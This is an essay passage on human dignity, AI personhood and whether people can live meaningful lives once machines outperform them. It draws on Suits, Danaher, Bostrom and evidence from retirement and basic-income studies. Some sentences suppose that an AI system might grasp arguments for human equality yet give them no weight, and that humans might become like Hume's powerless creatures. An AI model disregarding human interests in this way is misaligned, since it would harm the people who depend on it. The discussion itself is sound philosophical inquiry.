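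Boyd gives a good example of moral buffering in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of an AI ethics council at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The American military's Maven system uses AI to identify targets, and a person decides whether to fire. But according to news reports, that person has far too little time to check the information. It is hard to see much dignity in answering for a decision one had no real chance to make. Basing dignity on answerability also leaves out babies, just as Kant's threshold does.

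The Catholic Church bases dignity on a person's relationship with God. In his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, signed on 15 May 2026 (Axios, *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity*, 2026), Pope Leo XIV teaches that "human beings always transcend the sum of their achievements" (USCCB, *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, 2026). His reason is that God calls them to a full life, which they find in relationships and in giving themselves to others.

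Some Christian accounts make capability relevant to human worth. Thomas Aquinas located God's image chiefly in the intellect and concluded that angels bear it more perfectly than people do. By that reasoning, a machine with real understanding might also bear it more perfectly. Leo's emphasis on calling and relationship avoids this problem, because people don't earn a calling through intelligence. But his argument can persuade only people who believe in God, and it gives an AI system no reason to respect humans unless the system accepts the same premise.

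### Would AI persons devalue human ones?

In law, a person is anything that can hold rights and duties, including companies and, since 2017, New Zealand's Whanganui River. Chesterman (2026) thinks, in *From Slaves to Synths?*, that states could make AI systems legal persons but at present should not. If a car's software were a legal person, the carmaker could blame it for an accident, and the victim would have to sue a "person" that owned nothing. He also warns of "moral dilution", the risk that personhood will become an administrative label with no ethical meaning as the law creates more artificial persons.

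Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, see less danger in it. They describe personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society confers, and they think a society can confer some of them without the others. Courts can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage when its owner is out of reach. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its servers might keep running after its owner died. If it then harmed someone, a court could similarly seize its money or shut it down, without anyone having to give it a vote or decide whether it was conscious.

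Lawyers have treated ships and companies as legal persons for centuries, and people have not concluded that a human being is worth less. A more realistic fear is that people would lose political influence. In 2010 the US Supreme Court ruled that corporations may spend as much as they like on independent political advertising. Citizens kept their votes but faced richer competitors for attention. AI persons with property and the right to spend it on politics could compete with citizens on a larger scale, so which rights AIs receive matters more than whether the law calls them persons.

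Leibo and colleagues apply their view to moral as well as legal personhood. This creates a deeper problem, because a community that can confer personhood can also withdraw it. They could reply that communities have always done so, and the history of slavery supports this. But most people think that enslaved people were persons all along and that their owners were wrong about them. Someone who regards personhood purely as a useful convention can't easily say this. Chesterman raises the possibility that people will one day depend on whether AI recognises them.

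### Would a sound argument protect anyone?

What people are worth and how others treat them are separate questions. In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia had no authority over Cherokee land. Six years later, soldiers nevertheless forced about 16,000 Cherokee to move west under a treaty their government had never approved, and several thousand died.

Those with power may accept the argument and still change little. The European Union's treaties describe animals as sentient beings and require governments to take their welfare into account. Yet European farmers slaughter billions of chickens a year, many after short lives in crowded sheds.

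The Scottish philosopher David Hume made a similar point in 1751. He imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. He thought people should treat such creatures gently but would owe them no justice, because the rules of justice exist for their usefulness to those who have to live together as rough equals. Humans could become the weak creatures in his example. Most philosophers today reject Hume's conclusion, and Shulman and Bostrom warn that basing moral claims on bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". But he may have been right about how the strong tend to behave.

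Moral arguments sometimes influence the powerful. Enslaved people in the British Caribbean had no vote, yet in 1833 Parliament passed a law to end slavery after decades of campaigning that relied heavily on appeals to equal humanity. A major revolt in Jamaica had also shown how hard slavery would be to maintain. Even then, Parliament voted £20 million to compensate the slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved.

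The campaigners appealed to people who could feel ashamed. An AI system might understand every step of an argument for human equality and still give it no weight when deciding what to do.

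## Can a life go well when machines do everything better?

If AI systems gave human interests their full weight, so that everyone was safe, free and comfortably off, people would lose only their place as the most capable agents, and perhaps the sense that anyone needed them. The economist John Maynard Keynes had a similar worry in 1930. According to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026), he feared that humanity would be "deprived of its traditional purpose" once it had solved the problem of scarcity.

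If machines do everything better, people's lives might lack three things they value. The first is being useful to others, as a nurse is to her patients. The second is achieving something difficult, as an amateur does by finishing a marathon, even though this helps nobody. The third is adding to knowledge or changing history, as Darwin did.

Many people now get at least the first two from their jobs. In data from 2013, the jobs that machines could most easily take over tended to be less satisfying. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* finds that this was no longer true in 2023, because language models also threaten the work of teachers, therapists and senior executives.

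### Would games be enough?

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits argued that people who needed nothing would play games, and that this would be the ideal life. He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but the rules require a club, and the golfer accepts them because there would be no golf without them. Golfers don't wish they could use their hands (New Statesman, 2019). Outside games, Suits wrote, adding obstacles for no reason would be irrational (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

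Suits imagined machines that read people's minds and give them whatever they want. Anyone who built a house by hand would then be choosing an inefficient method, so carpentry would be a game. Science would be a game too if the machines already knew the answers. John Danaher, a legal scholar and philosopher at the University of Galway, calls such activities "games by default" on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018). But games would not fill all of life, since listening to music or talking to a friend involves no artificial obstacles.

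The philosopher Christopher Yorke objects that nobody can picture the life Suits describes. Suits urged people to start designing the games of the future but didn't say what those games would be like, and Yorke thinks people with endless time would tire even of chess. Danaher replies that people could keep moving on to new games, and that a machine's solution to a game may be beyond human understanding. In draughts, for example, computer scientists at the University of Alberta proved in 2007 that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, but people still play because nobody can memorise the solution.

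Suits himself raised a harder objection. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper has a vision of people who learn that they have only been playing games and decide that such lives are hardly worth living. They convince themselves that handmade houses are better than machine-made ones, and eventually ban the machines.

### Does a helicopter spoil the climb?

Whether games could be worth a lifetime's effort depends partly on whether difficulty has value in itself. The philosopher Gwen Bradford thinks it does. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she summarises the theory from her book *Achievement*, defining an achievement as a difficult process that someone carries out competently and that leads to a result. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most people, but it is for a man with one arm. The result may be worthless, such as standing on top of a mountain.

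Bradford bases the value of difficulty on perfectionism, the view that a good life consists in exercising characteristic human capacities well. She counts the will as one of these capacities, and difficult tasks exercise it a great deal.

By this account, climbing a mountain is worth no less when a machine can reach the top. A French pilot landed a helicopter on the summit of Everest in 2005, and hundreds of people still climb it every year. Their climb is as hard as it would be if helicopters didn't exist. Karlan (2023) similarly points out in *Human achievement and artificial intelligence* that a fighter jet's speed doesn't diminish the achievement of the fastest human sprinter.

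Karlan also considers Lee Sedol's complaint that even the top human Go player is no longer the best. If the universe contained only five Go players, all of them bad, being the best of the five would be worth very little. Karlan concludes that most of the value lies in how well someone plays, though he grants that some value is lost when a player is no longer the best. He is probably right about the value of Lee's games, but someone who gave up their childhood to become the best at Go has still lost what they were aiming for.

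Bradford's theory oddly implies that washing clothes with a washboard is an achievement. She replies that people usually have better things to do. That reply would be weaker in a life without need, where fewer things would compete for people's time. But she also notes that people already bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better, so they seem to value some difficulty for its own sake.

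### What if a machine already has the proof?

Proving a theorem differs from climbing a mountain because a mathematician usually wants to find out something that nobody knew. Suppose she proves a theorem a week after a machine did, without having seen the machine's proof. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) judge an achievement by the value of the outcome, how far the person brought it about, how much effort and time they put in, and whether they did it voluntarily. The machine's proof doesn't change the last three, but it makes her outcome less valuable because the theorem had already been proved.

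Proving a theorem can lose a kind of value that climbing a mountain never had. If a mathematician lets AI handle the hardest steps, she also contributes less to the result. Danaher and Nyholm call this kind of loss an "achievement gap" and expect it to spread through workplaces, especially where a machine makes the plans and people carry them out. Scripter (2024) replies in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered* that automation can also create chances for achievement, and considers the loss of autonomy more serious.

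The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) thinks people will still have plenty to do after a machine proves a theorem. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, he compares two nineteenth-century mathematicians. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using only arithmetic and roots can solve equations of the fifth degree or higher. Évariste Galois then explained why by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. Mathematicians have largely forgotten Abel's original proof, while Galois's ideas transformed algebra. People could still develop explanations like Galois's if machines produced proofs like Abel's.

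This division of labour would last only as long as machines were worse than people at inventing concepts. Klainerman doubts that they can do it, but Jacob Tsimerman expects them to soon. If machines produced the explanations too, people could still enjoy understanding them. A student who finally sees why Galois was right gains an understanding that nobody else can gain for her, even though Galois had it two centuries earlier. But she hasn't added anything to human knowledge. Of the three goods, contributing to knowledge is the most vulnerable, because it depends on discovering something before machines do.

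### The case for giving up work

Danaher (2019) would welcome the end of paid work. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* accepts that many people like their jobs, but argues that employment as a system is bad and getting worse. He says it puts workers under their bosses' power, offers less and less security and takes over their free time. But he admits that machines good enough to end paid work would also take over science and much charitable work, which many people find deeply meaningful.

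Danaher's book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) considers two responses to machines that outperform people. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, but according to the Dublin Review of Books, Danaher rejects this because it would make people too dependent on technology and keep them working. He prefers a "virtual utopia", in which people leave the important problems to machines and devote themselves to games, family and friends. He adds to Suits's definition of a game the condition that it serves no larger purpose, though the skills and friendships people develop in it are still real.

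Danaher thinks people would be freer to choose their own way of life if they didn't have to please an employer. He also argues that a furniture maker who doesn't need the money can concentrate on doing her work well, when she might otherwise have to work faster and worse than she would like. But this second argument overlooks that a furniture maker usually wants someone to sit in her chair, and might lose heart if everyone she knew already had a better one.

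Critics say that a life without the pursuit of knowledge or the relief of suffering would be poorer. Danaher answers that people may have a duty to let machines take over. If self-driving cars turned out to be much safer, for instance, it would be wrong to insist on driving. This is convincing for driving and surgery, where performing worse can kill someone. But a person who works on a theorem that a machine could prove faster harms nobody. And a surgeon who rightly lets a machine replace her may still lose much of what made her life worthwhile.

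### Which purposes would survive?

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow from deep redundancy, according to Hammerton's (2024) review of the same name. In shallow redundancy, people have no jobs, but Bostrom thinks they could live well if schools and communities taught them to enjoy art, sport, nature and conversation. In deep redundancy, even efforts at self-improvement are pointless because, for example, tiny robots could keep people fit while they slept and a machine could edit a language into their brains.

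Bostrom still thinks such lives could be very good. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily, and adds the enjoyment of beauty and truth. People could also set themselves arbitrary goals, as golfers do, which he calls artificial purpose. Some natural purposes would remain too, because a machine can't take over a task if the point is that a particular person does it:

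- Promises and personal wishes. If a man has promised to sing at his sister's wedding, he can't keep the promise by sending a better singer.
- Traditions. A community that built robots to perform its rituals would not really be keeping them up.
- Ancestors. A grandmother who hoped that her descendants would remember her wanted them to do it themselves.
- Relationships. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says that something would be lost if a robot secretly replaced a parent, even if nobody could tell the difference.
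- Roles in which people want a human. He mentions priests, politicians and prostitutes.

Bostrom compares such reasons to stars, which can't be seen during the day because the sun is so bright. He thinks that once people had dealt with hunger, disease and injustice, they would notice these "quiet values" more and could reasonably give them more weight.

On some theories of meaning, these lives would still lack something. Hammerton notes that the philosopher Thaddeus Metz thinks a meaningful life must produce value in the world, which people could hardly do if their efforts were redundant. Bostrom asks why it wouldn't be enough to love and appreciate what is good. Hammerton finds this alternative plausible but thinks Bostrom doesn't defend it against its rivals. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh extra pleasure against lost meaning, so readers can't judge whether the exchange is worthwhile.

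### Is being wanted as good as being needed?

Some of Bostrom's purposes look contrived. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* gives the example of one person arranging to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to help. The review calls this kind of solution "a little gimmicky". A grandfather might enjoy mending things for his family until he found out they had been breaking them on purpose. The wedding song is different because the sister would want her brother to sing even if he had plenty of other things to do.

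The review also expresses doubt that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from someone's genes and training exactly how much they would ever lift, weightlifting might not be very exciting. This would matter more to spectators than to lifters, who would still have to lift the weight. Spectators could avoid the prediction, just as people avoid hearing the score of a match they have recorded.

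Joanna Bryson, who studies the ethics of AI, told Wired that most of humanity has had to get used to being "less-than-best since we were in first grade", as quoted by NAB Amplify. People still enjoy pub quizzes and local football matches. She thinks AI mainly threatens an elite used to being the most creative. Astral Codex Ten adds that most people never make a unique contribution to the world.

Both are right that a good life doesn't require being the best. But average plumbers have work today because the best one can't be in every kitchen at once. Developers can copy software, so once robots learned plumbing, every kitchen could have the best plumber, and nobody would need an average one. People have always lived with being less capable than someone else, but very few have lived in a society that had no practical use for them. Losing usefulness is therefore a greater worry than losing achievement,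 and people would have to find most of their remaining usefulness among friends and family.

### How do people live without necessary work?

Many experts expect AI to unsettle people's sense of who they are. When Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked technology experts about life in 2040, their main prediction was that people will have to reimagine what it means to be human (Rainie, 2024). They wondered what would happen to the self-worth of workers who see AI master their skills, and how much control people would feel they had once AI acted on their behalf. Most also expected people to be healthier and richer and to have more leisure. Canvassing of this kind records the opinions of interested experts, who have no special knowledge of how people will feel.

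People who already live without necessary work are better evidence. Retirees do fairly well on the whole. *The Effects of Retirement on Sense of Purpose in Life* (2021), by Ayse Yemiscigil, Nattavudh Powdthavee and Ashley Whillans, found that retirement increased Americans' sense of purpose, mainly among poorer people who left jobs they disliked. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans as they reached retirement. Life satisfaction stayed about the same for those who had been employed but rose a lot for those who had been unemployed, although neither their free time nor their usefulness had changed much. Hetschko and colleagues think this is because nobody expects a pensioner to have a job. Some of the misery of unemployment, perhaps including that in Marienthal, may therefore come from breaking the social norm of having a job, and that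 norm could disappear if nobody worked.

Feeling useless seems to be bad for people. Tara Gruenewald and colleagues (2007) followed Americans in their seventies for seven years and found that those who rarely or never felt useful to others were more likely to become disabled or die. Poor health may explain part of this link, because it makes it harder to be useful. The researchers adjusted for people's health at the start, but such adjustments are never perfect.

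Lottery winners show what happens when unearned income arrives earlier in life. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) surveyed Swedish players 5 to 22 years after a draw, and those who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than those who had won little or nothing. But most Swedish winners keep working, so this is better evidence that unearned money benefits people than that they can do without work.

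Danaher relies on trials of basic income, a regular payment with no conditions. He writes that recipients do not become idle but invest in themselves and their families. A large American trial, which Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024, had less favorable results. A thousand people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked a little over an hour less a week than a comparison group and spent most of the extra time on leisure, with no clear overall improvement in their education. But the extra leisure is a problem only if you think people ought to be productive, and Danaher himself defends idleness. The payments were also too small and too brief to free most people from work.

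Danaher suggests looking at the very rich, who already live almost without material need. Darwin is an encouraging example, since family money let him spend decades on research without a paid job. But he could still discover something that no person or machine knew. Idle heirs today also live among people who need one another, and they can run a charity or pay for a hospital if they want to be useful.

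The evidence therefore makes it likely that people can live well without a job, but there is much less evidence on whether they can live well when nobody is needed. A retired nurse can look back on forty years of caring for patients, and her daughter may still rely on her to look after the children. Someone born after machines had taken over both tasks would have no such career to look back on, and might have to find purpose in being wanted by other people without being needed by them.
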